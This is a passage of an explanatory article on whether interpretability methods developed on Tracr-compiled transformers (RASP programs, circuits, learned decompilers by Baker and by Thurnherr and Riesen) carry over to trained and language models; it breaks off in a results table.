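# Whether methods for interpreting compiled transformers carry over to models trained on natural data

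## Compiled, trained and in-between transformers

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Its behavior depends on its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers normally set the weights by gradient descent, a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error on example data. This produces a working network but no description of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide that description by working out the steps a particular network takes to turn its input into its output.

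Such descriptions are hard to check. If a researcher concludes that a network sorts numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one, there is normally no independent record of the network's method to compare with that conclusion. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a compiler of the same name, which turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Researchers have since recovered programs from compiled weights and used compiled transformers to test interpretability tools, because the right answer is known in advance. It remains unclear how far these successes extend to transformers whose weights come from training, especially those trained on natural text.

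### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single letters in the examples below. The network holds a vector for each position, which at the start encodes the token and its position. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) treats the running total as a "residual stream", a shared memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

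Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer contains one or more heads, and two matrices describe each head. Write x for the residual stream, with one row per position. The head first computes a grid of weights

A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)

where softmax turns each row into positive numbers that sum to 1. The entry in row i and column j is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The head then adds A x W_OV to the residual stream. So W_QK settles where each position looks, and W_OV settles what the head copies from there and which dimensions it puts the copy in.

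The other kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately, without using information from the others. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (in Tracr's case, replacing negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A wide enough MLP can approximate practically any function of that vector.

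### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turned this division of labour into a small programming language, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Finite state machines are a natural abstract model for recurrent networks, an older architecture, and RASP was meant to provide a similar model for transformers. Everything in a RASP program is either a sequence as long as the input or a square grid with one row and one column per position. The program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

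Elementwise operations, such as `indices + 1`, compute a new sequence position by position and correspond to MLP layers. To combine information from different positions, a program must use `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares two sequences under some condition and returns a grid that marks, for each position, which positions satisfy the condition. `aggregate` takes this grid and a sequence of values, and computes the average of the marked values for each position. Programs cannot contain loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

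The example throughout is `frac_prevs`, a three-line program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Weiss and her colleagues first used it as a helper in a program that checks whether brackets balance, where the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing ones gives the running balance. The example input is x a c x.

For the tokens "x", "a", "c", "x", the first line, `is_x = (tokens == "x")`, is elementwise and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second, `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`, marks for each position the positions up to and including itself. The third, `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`, averages `is_x` over the marked positions, so the output is 1/1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4.

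*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes RASP as a human-readable language for specifying transformer weights. In the original version, however, Weiss and colleagues worked out only how many layers and heads a program would need, and considered the weights themselves beyond their scope.

### How Tracr writes the weights

Tracr fills in the numbers, in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, every operation is a node, and the output is the end point.
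2. It works out which values each node can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. With up to four tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
3. It translates each node, independently of the others, into a piece of a transformer from a library of hand-designed pieces. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which often amount to lookup tables. A `select` becomes a W_QK matrix and the matching `aggregate` a W_OV matrix.
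4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that each comes after everything it depends on. Heuristics merge layers where pieces can run in parallel, and the result is sometimes larger than it needs to be.
5. It puts the pieces together around a common residual stream. Every variable in the program gets its own subspace, at right angles to all the others, and keeps it through the whole network.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices for a standard transformer, without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most trained transformers include.

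Steps 3 and 5 matter most for what follows. Tracr translates each operation independently of its neighbours, so a reader can work out one layer at a time and then combine the results. It also gives every variable its own subspace, so nothing one layer writes can interfere with what another has stored. There is no particular reason for gradient descent to produce either property.

In compiled form, `frac_prevs` has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold inputs: one for each possible token, including a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence; one for each possible position; and one that is always 1, which the layers use as a constant. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and both start empty. The table shows the final residual stream, leaving out the beginning-of-sequence position.

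| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token dimension equal to 1 | `tokens:x` | `tokens:a` | `tokens:c` | `tokens:x` |
| Position dimension equal to 1 | `indices:0` | `indices:1` | `indices:2` | `indices:3` |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` (from the first MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` (from the second attention layer) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Two of the network's four layers do nothing. Tracr's architecture always starts with an attention layer, but this program doesn't need one yet, so that layer leaves the stream unchanged. The first MLP layer reads the token dimensions and writes `is_x`. The second attention layer computes its attention pattern from the position dimensions, reads `is_x` for the values, and writes the average into `frac_prevs`. The second MLP layer also leaves the stream unchanged.

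In the attention step, softmax, a smooth operation, imitates a yes-or-no selection. Tracr gives a score of 1 to every position that the program selects, 1/2 to the beginning-of-sequence token and 0 to the rest, then multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax. When the network processes the "c", the first three letters each score 100, the beginning-of-sequence token 50 and the final "x" 0. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the three letters each get almost exactly a third of the attention, and averaging their values of 1, 0 and 0 gives 1/3. The beginning-of-sequence token receives non-negligible attention only when the program selects nothing.

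### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Someone given these weights without the program would have to reconstruct the program, and the usual first step is to find which parts of the network matter. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of the network's graph of components and connections that suffices to reproduce a particular behaviour. The circuit in the compiled `frac_prevs` consists of the first MLP layer and the second attention layer, with the connections that feed them and carry the result to the output. The other two layers are not part of it.

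Researchers look for circuits mainly by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and observing how the output changes. In the example, setting the first MLP layer's output to zero turns every answer into 0, while zeroing the idle first attention layer changes nothing. Many researchers prefer to substitute the component's average activation, or its activation on a different input. The last of these, an interchange intervention, is the most informative. If the network runs on x a c x, but its first MLP layer is given the output it would have had on c x a a, `is_x` becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. The network should then answer 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, as if it had seen the second input. Zeroing a component can show that it matters, but this test also supports a claim about which variable the component computes.

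Whether ablating a component changes a network's output can depend on what replaces the component's activations. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built networks to contain known circuits and ablated their components. Only components inside the circuits affected the output when the replacements were average activations, but some components outside them also did when the replacements were zeros. This may mean that the circuits are not entirely accurate, but it also fits a widespread view that zero is an unreliable replacement, since the activations it replaces may never be zero when the network runs normally.

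An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the network computes. For a circuit, the common test is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the network still performs the task. A program can be compared with the network more directly. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from trained transformers and measures the share of inputs on which program and network make the same predictions at every position scored in training. It requires at least 90 per cent. A faithful explanation also reproduces the network's mistakes, so if a trained network miscounts on long inputs, a correct `frac_prevs` program is not faithful to it.

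A program is also more informative than a circuit. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers usually find a circuit for inputs of one length and one template, and that it does not directly yield an algorithm for all lengths. Recovering a full program from weights is called decompilation, and even a faithful result may not be the only one possible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can correspond to many circuits and one circuit to many algorithms. These difficulties are a large part of the appeal of compiled models, whose programs are known from the start.

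### Superposition

Tracr makes the residual stream as wide as the program requires. A trained network has a fixed width, and it may perform better by storing more variables than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks and named it superposition.

A network with two dimensions can represent three variables by assigning them directions 120 degrees apart. Reading any one variable then picks up minus one half of each of the others. If only one variable is active at a time, replacing negative numbers with zero removes this interference. If two are active together, each reads as 1/2 when it should read as 1. Superposition is therefore useful when variables are mostly inactive and seldom active together.

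*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the possible cases for a network of this kind with n possible variables and m dimensions. If the network represents at most m variables, their directions can all be at right angles, but if it represents more, some directions must overlap. In the overlapping case, it may represent all n variables or only some of them. A compiled model always has more dimensions than it needs, by construction. This makes it easy to read, but it also means that a tool can do well on compiled models even if it can't separate overlapping directions.

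### Six kinds of model

Researchers have built several types of transformer that fall between compiled transformers and language models, largely because those two differ so much. The table arranges the intermediate types by how much of the network comes from training.

| Type | Source of the weights | What the network learns from | Is the algorithm known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | A compiler writes all of them | Nothing | Yes |
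| Compressed | A compiler, plus one trained matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions | A compiled model | Largely, though the matrix can change how the network encodes a variable |
| Distilled | Gradient descent from random values | A compiled model, which it imitates layer by layer | Approximately, as far as the imitation succeeds |
| Semi-synthetic | Gradient descent, under interventions that force a chosen circuit | A synthetic task and the chosen circuit | Yes, down to which head or layer does what |
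| Task-trained | Ordinary gradient descent | One synthetic task | No |
| Language model | Ordinary gradient descent | Natural text or code | No |

Lindner and colleagues introduced compressed models along with the compiler. Baker (2023) made the distilled models for *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at Cambridge. He gave them the same architecture as compressed models, but started every weight from a random value and trained them to match the output of each layer of a compiled original. Gupta and colleagues made the 86 semi-synthetic models, 85 of which implement circuits from Tracr programs. Their training method fixes which head or MLP layer computes each variable, while gradient descent determines the directions that store it.

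Task-trained models are the first in the list for which nobody knows the right interpretation. A network trained on the outputs of `frac_prevs` may not have learned `frac_prevs`, because many algorithms can compute the same outputs. Weiss and colleagues found an example in sorting. Their RASP program needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer learned to sort with about 99 per cent accuracy. The attention patterns were fairly uniform, which suggests that the networks took advantage of the small alphabet by counting how often each letter occurs and working out the sorted order from the counts.

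Baker uses the word "natural" for his distilled models, and Gupta and colleagues use it for task-trained ones, but neither kind was trained on natural text. Baker describes his models as being as close as possible to a conventional transformer, such as a GPT-style language model. He acknowledges that they learn under more constraints, though, and the layer-by-layer imitation is a strong one.

There are therefore two gaps between the compiled models and the language models. One is the step from written to trained weights. Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence of this gap for `frac_prevs`. They plotted the output weights of the first MLP layer in three networks that perform the task, one compiled, one semi-synthetic and one task-trained. The two trained networks have very similar weight distributions, while the compiled network's looks quite different. In compiled networks generally, most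 weights and activations are zero. Similar weight distributions are weak evidence of a similar mechanism, but the difference from the compiled network is enough to cause problems for any tool that relies on those zeros.

The other gap is between synthetic tasks and natural text. A task-trained model performs one task that can be defined in a sentence. Predicting the next word involves many subtasks at once, and the output is a set of probabilities rather than a single correct answer. A study of task-trained models can therefore provide evidence about the first gap without providing any about this one. The reverse experiment, using compiled weights on natural text, is not possible because nobody can write a language model as a RASP program. Gupta and colleagues came closest with the remaining model in their collection, which they trained to implement a simplified version of a circuit that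 other researchers had reported in the language model GPT-2. It has six layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it performs a single task.

### What it would mean for a result to transfer

Claims that a method "transfers" from compiled models are of three kinds, and evidence for one kind may have little bearing on the others.

In the most literal sense, a method that is itself a neural network carries over if the same trained tool still works on a new kind of network. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler on about 533,000 pairs of compiled weights and RASP programs. It would transfer in this sense if it produced correct programs from the weights of trained models without further training. They list the difference between sparse compiled weights and dense, unstructured trained ones among the obstacles to practical use, and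 propose compressed models as a next step. Tan and colleagues trained a network to pick out circuits and tested it on networks it had not seen, in 16 new pairs of model and task. Its median score was 0.946, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the connections. All the pairs were semi-synthetic, however, so the result concerns transfer to new tasks and does not show whether the tool would work on a different kind of model.

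In a looser sense, a method carries over if it works after being retrained on the new kind of model. Baker trained three separate decompilers, one each for compiled, compressed and distilled models. Success would show that the method does not depend on the peculiarities of compiled weights. But retraining requires many networks labelled with the correct program. Distillation can supply them, since each distilled model inherits its label from a compiled one. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so there may be no labelled language models to retrain on.

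In another kind of transfer, a tool's test results on compiled models predict how well it will work elsewhere. Benchmarks need this kind of transfer, including benchmarks for tools that involve no training. Sun and Toneva relied on it when they developed a score for whether two networks use the same algorithm. The score compares the networks' internal vectors and requires no description of the algorithm. They first calibrated it on six hand-coded RASP transformers, with 100 trained variants of each. All six check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. Variants of the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

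Sun and Toneva then applied the score to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. A few pairs across the two families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why. The agreement is encouraging for the predictive kind of transfer, but it is agreement with other researchers' circuit analyses, which can't be checked against a written program as the results for the permutation checkers could.

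## Four views of how far the results carry over

Researchers disagree about what the work on compiled transformers implies for trained ones. Some expect to reach trained networks gradually, by retraining the same tools on less and less artificial weights. Others value compiled models only as a preliminary test. A third group would rather start with trained networks, and a fourth redesigns the network so that training can only produce a readable model. These views are partly compatible, and a few researchers have sympathy for more than one.

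### Reaching trained networks by stages

Baker thinks the best way to understand a transformer is to recover the program it implements, because a program describes the computation exactly and in a form people are used to reading. The usual alternative is to trace activations through the network over many inputs, but Baker thinks this is impractical for large models and liable to mislead.

Baker trained a neural network to predict the program from the weights Tracr produced. He calls this a meta-model, meaning any model that takes another model's parameters as input. Since Tracr follows fixed rules, an ordinary program could apply them in reverse, but Baker rejected this option because an exact inverse would work only on weights from Tracr and would be of little use on an opaque network trained in the normal way. The meta-model's answers are approximate, but he argues that an approximate method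 generalises much more easily to less artificial weights.

The stages, from compiled to compressed to distilled models, are meant to make that generalisation manageable by giving the decompiler a known program to learn from at each one. Baker also proposed starting each new decompiler from the one trained on compiled models. Because that decompiler would already have learned much of the task, it should need fewer compressed and distilled models, each of which requires its own training run.

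Baker also proposed adding reordered copies of each network to the decompiler's training data, which could teach it to ignore the order of neurons. That order is arbitrary because if two neurons in an MLP layer swap places, and the weights that read from them change to match, the network computes exactly the same function. Other researchers had already trained on reordered copies of plain MLP networks. Baker knew of no equivalent for transformers, where attention heads complicate the reordering, but he thought one was possible.

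One difficulty for this view is that the labels become less reliable as training determines more of the model. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting program and found that it still sorted almost perfectly but stored its variables differently. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each position a token might move to, while the compressed one appeared to use a single number. They call this a setback, because the compiler's annotations are no longer an exact ground truth, but also an opportunity to learn how networks tend to represent things. When Baker built his own compressed models, he discarded those that differed too much from the originals. This protects the labels but keeps the models close to compiled ones, which limits how much each stage can achieve.

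The last step, to networks trained without a compiled teacher, is the hardest. Every RASP program has a matching transformer, but Baker admits that RASP can't represent every transformer, so there may be no program to find. His partial success with distilled models still encouraged him, and he took it as a sign that the same basic components emerge repeatedly from random starting weights. That inference seems too strong, since the layer-by-layer imitation pushes each network towards its teacher's components.

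Meta-models have since been applied to language models by reading activations instead of weights. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. The weights of a large language model are too big to fit in a meta-model's input, and it is unclear where the correct answers for training a meta-model to read them would come from. Reading the weights of a single layer or attention head looks more feasible. Activation oracles also have a faithfulness problem, because their answers about what a model is "thinking" can be plausible but wrong.

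### Compiled models as a minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues make a more modest case for compiled models. They compare interpretability research to developing a microscope lens with no familiar object to try it on, and compiled models are meant to be the familiar objects. If a tool for locating a network's variables can't find `is_x` in the compiled `frac_prevs`, there is probably something wrong with the tool or how it is being used. A tool that does find `is_x` may still fail on a trained network, so they want researchers to treat such evaluations as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

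They give several reasons for caution. Each variable in a compiled model lines up with its own dimensions, so a tool may succeed by exploiting that arrangement. Compiled models are also more likely to fit how researchers already think about transformers, whereas trained networks may use a greater variety of algorithms. RASP also leaves out some of what language models do. It was designed for tasks with a discrete output, while the circuits in a language model often work by making some tokens a little more or less likely. Trained attention heads can also give different positions different amounts of weight, whereas a `select` is all-or-nothing.

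A better compiler could remove many of these differences. For example, it could rotate the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions, or learn each layer separately before combining them. Even then, Lindner and colleagues expect compiled models to be simpler than real ones.

On this view, a method's failure on compiled models should count as stronger evidence than a success. But its proponents also mention that some methods might depend on features that only real models have, which would weaken the evidence from failures as well. For example, a tool for separating overlapping directions has nothing to separate in an ordinary compiled model. A poor score is a strong reason to reject a tool only if the compiled model satisfies the tool's assumptions.

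Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled weights more directly, by replacing part of a trained network with a small compiled piece to check whether researchers have understood that part. They cite Nanda and colleagues (2023), who did something similar by hand with a transformer trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Replacing some components with idealised versions could even improve the network's performance, which is strong evidence for the explanation of how those components work. This use avoids much of the worry about transfer because the test takes place in the trained network itself.

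Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument for their semi-synthetic models. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey with 29 authors, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also list compiled models, and models trained to contain a chosen circuit, among the ways to build benchmarks with known answers. But their most demanding standard is a fair comparison with other methods on real-world tasks. They also warn that a focus on small toy models could encourage methods that fail in more realistic settings. Their example is a small trained transformer, and the warning seems to apply more strongly to compiled ones. The survey is a synthesis by the research organisation Apollo Research, and its positions are not necessarily those of each author.

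### Starting from trained networks

Thurnherr has also doubted the whole approach. Because compiled weights are so much tidier than trained ones, he did not expect his decompiler to work on trained networks, and he thought that training a new one for them might not work either. He also worried about scale, because his decompiler was far larger than the networks it could decompile, and about RASP itself, which he compared to assembly code. RASP is easier to read than raw weights, but a billion lines of it would reveal little about a model's goals or plans.

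If trained weights are so different, it may be better to study them first and see what can be interpreted. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using Dyck languages. A Dyck language consists of strings in which several types of bracket balance correctly, so [()] belongs to it and ([)] does not. The textbook method uses a stack, which stores each opening bracket and removes it when its partner arrives. A transformer could imitate a stack with an attention head that always attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Other researchers had observed this pattern in some trained networks and had worked out by hand how a transformer could produce it.

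Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training doesn't usually lead to this solution. Their networks predicted the brackets well, but most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack, and the patterns changed with the random starting weights. Wen and colleagues also proved that correct predictions are compatible with a wide range of attention patterns, including one that spreads attention evenly over all earlier positions. They argue that "myopic" methods, which examine individual components in isolation, can mislead because the rest of the network affects what a component does.

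The same reasoning applies to the independent layers of a Tracr model, which are also a hand-designed construction.

The paper's title is stronger than its conclusions. Wen and colleagues see no conflict between their results and research aimed at a circuit-level understanding of a particular model, and they accept that readable attention patterns can emerge, though perhaps infrequently. Their theorems concern which solutions exist and leave open how the architecture and training procedure together favour some solutions over others, which strongly affects how often trained networks will be readable in practice.

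Sharkey and colleagues raise a related concern about the units of analysis, arguing that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. One neuron or head may respond to several unrelated things, and a single representation may be spread over more than one layer. The most popular alternative is sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at any time. But Sharkey and colleagues report substantial problems with this method too, and consider the right choice of units an open question.

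Huang and colleagues are more optimistic, but only about networks that can handle longer inputs than they were trained on. They note that theory shows transformers can carry out RASP-like computations, but not that trained transformers do so in a way people can understand. Compiling a program has the same limitation. They rely on a conjecture about length generalisation to decide where to look for programs. The conjecture is that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Networks that handle longer inputs are then a good place to look for short programs. Other networks may be relying on heuristics that no short program captures.

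Huang and colleagues do not expect to decompile every trained network. If a network fails to generalise and they can't extract a program from it, they regard this as a discovery about the network, not a failure of the method. Their claim that generalising networks contain short programs is still testable, because one can measure length generalisation without decompiling anything. Individual failures are harder to interpret because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, their method could miss a program that is there, for instance if they can't replace the network's layer normalisation with a simpler linear operation.

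They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because the training data covers so much, including grammar and knowledge of the world. But a language model might contain small programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Their best evidence is the induction head, an attention head found in real language models that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. One of the programs they extracted from a small trained transformer has the same structure.

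### Changing the network instead

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen avoid having to interpret ordinary trained weights by training a restricted kind of transformer that they can convert into code. They build on Tracr, but let gradient descent find the program. The model's representations and attention choices are discrete, and each attention head writes its output to a separate place instead of adding it to a shared total. As in a compiled model, this separation keeps variables from interfering with each other.

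This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on training happening to produce readable structure. It also largely removes the problem of faithfulness, since the code comes directly from the network. Huang and colleagues place two later projects, by Lai-Dang and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the same line of work. They distinguish all three from their own method, which is meant for normal transformers trained in standard ways.

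Sharkey and colleagues make the broader case for designing models to be interpretable. Training a model purely for performance and interpreting it afterwards may not be the best way to get one that is both capable and interpretable. Interpreting it afterwards can also take a lot of compute, because sparse dictionary learning typically involves training an extra network for every layer studied. Besides discrete representations, they discuss sparse weights, activation functions that leave most neurons inactive, and architectures without layer normalisation. A developer could also fine-tune an existing model to be more interpretable, which may take far less compute than training a new one.

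Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to encourage interpretable activations have so far produced models that perform worse than ordinary ones. Superposition has also tended to persist, which reduces the benefit. Even a fully successful method would not explain the language models already in use unless someone could convert them to an interpretable form.

This view overlaps somewhat with the previous one. Huang and colleagues use a linear replacement for layer normalisation, and cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning can prepare trained language models for such a replacement with little loss in performance. Small modifications of this sort may be enough to make some trained networks readable.

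### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five points, which are partly independent of each other.

1. Whether readable structure survives training. The staged approach needs this structure to fade gradually. If it disappears abruptly somewhere between compiled and ordinary trained weights, a decompiler will gain little from having practised on the earlier stages. Friedman and colleagues don't need it to survive at all, because their architecture enforces it.

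2. Whether one can read layers separately. Tracr guarantees this, and Baker's distillation roughly preserves it. Wen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that ordinary training does. Huang and colleagues depend on it less, as they translate the whole network first and then check each simplification by its effect on the output.

3. Whether trained networks contain short programs. The word "short" is important here. Huang and colleagues prove that, if layer normalisation is replaceable by a linear operation, an exact program always exists for the type of transformer they study. But its length grows exponentially with the size of the network, so nobody could read it without drastic simplification. They expect a short equivalent mainly in networks that generalise to longer inputs. Baker's approach needs short programs to be common.

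4. Whether test scores carry over. For the "minimum bar" argument, it is enough if tools that fail on compiled models usually fail on trained ones too. Anyone who uses compiled models to choose the best of several tools needs something stronger, which is that the tools come out in roughly the same order on both.

5. What natural text adds. A method might work on every network trained on a single synthetic task and still fail on language models. Huang and colleagues' suggestion about small programs inside language models is a possible middle position, but testing it requires some way to isolate one task from everything else the model does.

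## Decompilers tested on increasingly trained weights

Baker's thesis seems to be the only direct test of the staged approach. Baker tested his decompilers on compiled models and then on compressed and distilled ones, and they became less accurate at each stage. Several other things also changed between stages, so it is hard to say how much of the decline comes from the trained weights. Thurnherr and Riesen built a similar decompiler that performed much better than Baker's on compiled models, but they tested it only on those.

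### How a network learns to decompile

A learned decompiler needs many examples that pair a network's weights with the program the network runs. These pairs are easy to produce with a compiler, which derives the weights from the program. But people have written far too few RASP programs by hand, so both projects generated random ones.

Thurnherr and Riesen start with a pool that contains only `tokens` and `indices`. Their algorithm repeatedly picks an operation, fills its inputs from the pool and adds the resulting variable to the pool. It picks from five operations: `select`, `aggregate`, `Map` (which applies a function to one sequence), `SequenceMap` (which combines two sequences position by position) and `SelectorWidth` (which counts how many positions a `select` has marked). After a while, the algorithm starts removing variables from the pool once it has used them. Most operations have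 several inputs and one output, so the pool shrinks until a single variable remains, which becomes the program's output.

Many random programs are unusable. Tracr fails on some valid ones, and can take several minutes on those that use `SequenceMap` repeatedly. Thurnherr and Riesen filtered these out and kept about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. Baker used a similar generator and also gave up on programs that took too long to compile. A machine with 12 threads produced about 55 pairs of programs and weights per second. A drawback of the filtering is that it limits the decompilers' data to programs that Tracr handles easily.

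Both decompilers are transformers, so the weights they take as input must be converted into a sequence of tokens. Thurnherr and Riesen make one token from each weight matrix. They flatten the matrix into a vector, add a few numbers that record its shape, position and role in the network, and pad the result with zeros so that all tokens have the same length. Baker cuts the weights into blocks of up to 512 numbers and labels each block with the type of layer it comes from.

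The programs become tokens too. Baker uses five for each line: the operation, up to three inputs and the name of the resulting variable. In this format, `frac_prevs` would look like this:

| Operation | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Map` | `==` | `tokens` | none | `v1` |
| `Select` | `<=` | `indices` | `indices` | `v2` |
| `Aggregate` | `v1` | `v2` | none | `v3` |

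The inputs can be functions, comparisons or variables, but apparently not constants, so the table doesn't show that the first line looks for the letter "x". Even a perfect prediction in this format would leave out a small part of the program.

The first two lines don't depend on each other, so a programmer could write them in either order. Baker sorts the lines by how many steps they are from the inputs, and breaks ties alphabetically, so that each program has one correct form and a correct program isn't marked wrong for its order. In training, the decompiler receives the weights and assigns a probability to every possible token at each place in the program, and gradient descent makes the correct tokens more likely.

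Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler generates a program one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it, as a language model does, while Baker's predicts all the tokens at once. Baker thought that generating one token at a time would make the programs more coherent, but he had no time to try it.

### Results on compiled weights

Thurnherr and Riesen tested their decompiler on 1,000 newly generated programs. In free generation, it reproduced 26 per cent of them exactly. Of all the programs it produced, 91 per cent compiled and 73 per cent were functionally equivalent to the original, giving the same outputs for the same inputs.

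In another test, the decompiler saw the correct program up to each token and had to predict only the next one. This raised the share of exact matches to 30 per cent, but only 60 per cent of the outputs compiled and 41 per cent were equivalent. Seeing the correct program can make these results worse when the decompiler would have put the lines in a different order. Suppose it starts `frac_prevs` with `prevs`, when the correct program starts with `is_x`. Writing freely, it can add `is_x` next and end up with an equivalent program. But in this test it sees `is_x` as the first line instead of its own `prevs`, so it writes `prevs` next because that line is still missing. The assembled output then contains `prevs` twice and lacks `is_x`.

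The 73 per cent figure depends on what counts as equivalent. When Thurnherr and Riesen analysed their dataset, they treated two programs as implementing the same function if both gave the same outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. They presumably applied a similar test to the decompiler's programs. Some of the differences that such a test ignores are harmless. In one of their examples, the decompiler confused a function that removes minus signs with one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The program applied the function to a count, which is never negative, so the mistake didn't change the output.

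Other matches may be too easy. A program that computes a number from 1 to 5 and then checks whether it is less than 6 always answers "true". Any other program that always answers "true" is equivalent to it, even if the two have nothing else in common. Baker found that random programs often give the same output for every input. Thurnherr and Riesen don't report how common this is in their data, but in a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program, while only about 5 per cent were exact duplicates.

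A decompiler could therefore get some programs right by defaulting to a common trivial program. Thurnherr first suspected that trivial programs explained why so many inexact outputs were equivalent, but after investigating he concluded that the decompiler could also recover more complex functions. A fairer score would leave out programs with constant outputs. The duplicates also suggest that a few test programs had appeared in training, which would slightly inflate the number of exact matches.

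Even a non-trivial match doesn't show that the decompiler found the method the network uses. Thurnherr and Riesen count an equivalent program as a valid decompilation, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the network will do. If the aim is to understand how the network does it, the success rate is somewhere between 26 and 73 per cent.

Baker's decompiler also scored 73 per cent at best on compiled models, but that is the share of individual tokens it predicted correctly. It got only about 0.3 per cent of whole programs right (0.4 per cent in his summary table), and he did not test for functional equivalence. The closest comparison is the share of programs with at least 90 per cent of their tokens correct, which was about 85 per cent for Thurnherr and Riesen and 13 per cent for Baker. Thurnherr and Riesen's figure comes from the easier test, in which the decompiler sees the correct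 preceding tokens, so the real difference is probably smaller.

Baker's scoring also penalized some mistakes heavily. If the decompiler left out one line, all the later lines moved up one place and counted as wrong, even if otherwise correct. It often left out lines because Tracr merges operations that can run in parallel into the same layer. An `Aggregate` sometimes needs an MLP layer as well as an attention head, and a `Map` that shares that MLP layer is hard to spot. In one case, the decompiler predicted a single `Map` where the program had four. It also confused functions with similar weights, such as "less than" and "less than or equal to".

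An ordinary program could decompile compiled weights better than either decompiler does. To invert the compiled `frac_prevs`, it could run every possible token through the first MLP layer and record the outputs, which are 1 for "x" and 0 for everything else. The attention layer's W_QK matrix gives a score for every pair of positions. The scores are high when the second position is no later than the first, which corresponds to the `<=` in the program. The W_OV matrix shows that the attention layer reads `is_x` and writes `frac_prevs`. Since every variable has its own subspace, this works one layer at a time for any compiled program. Baker describes such a procedure and credits it to Friedman, Wettig and Chen, although their conversion to code was designed for the restricted transformers they trained themselves.

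Good results on compiled weights are therefore of little interest in themselves, except as a starting point for work on trained weights.

### Results on compressed and distilled models

Baker made both kinds of model by training a student network to imitate a compiled teacher. For an input x, he minimised

L(x) = loss(f(x), f̂(x)) + Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))²

where f(x) is the teacher's final output and hᵢ(x) the output of its layer i, and the same symbols with hats stand for the student. In Baker's early trials, the compressed models had a residual stream half as wide as the original.

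Baker needed both terms. When he trained compressed models to match only the teacher's layers, their final outputs agreed with the teacher's only about 70 per cent of the time, and some never agreed. Adding the term for the final output raised this to 98 per cent. Matching the final output alone isn't enough either, because many of the random programs give the same answer to every input, and a compressed model can easily learn that answer without learning the program. Baker therefore rejected compressed models that matched fewer than 90 per cent of the teacher's outputs or whose layers differed too much from the teacher's.

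The table shows how his three decompilers did on networks that they had not seen in training.

| | Compiled | Compressed | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the dataset | about 900,000 | 150,000 | 71,000 |
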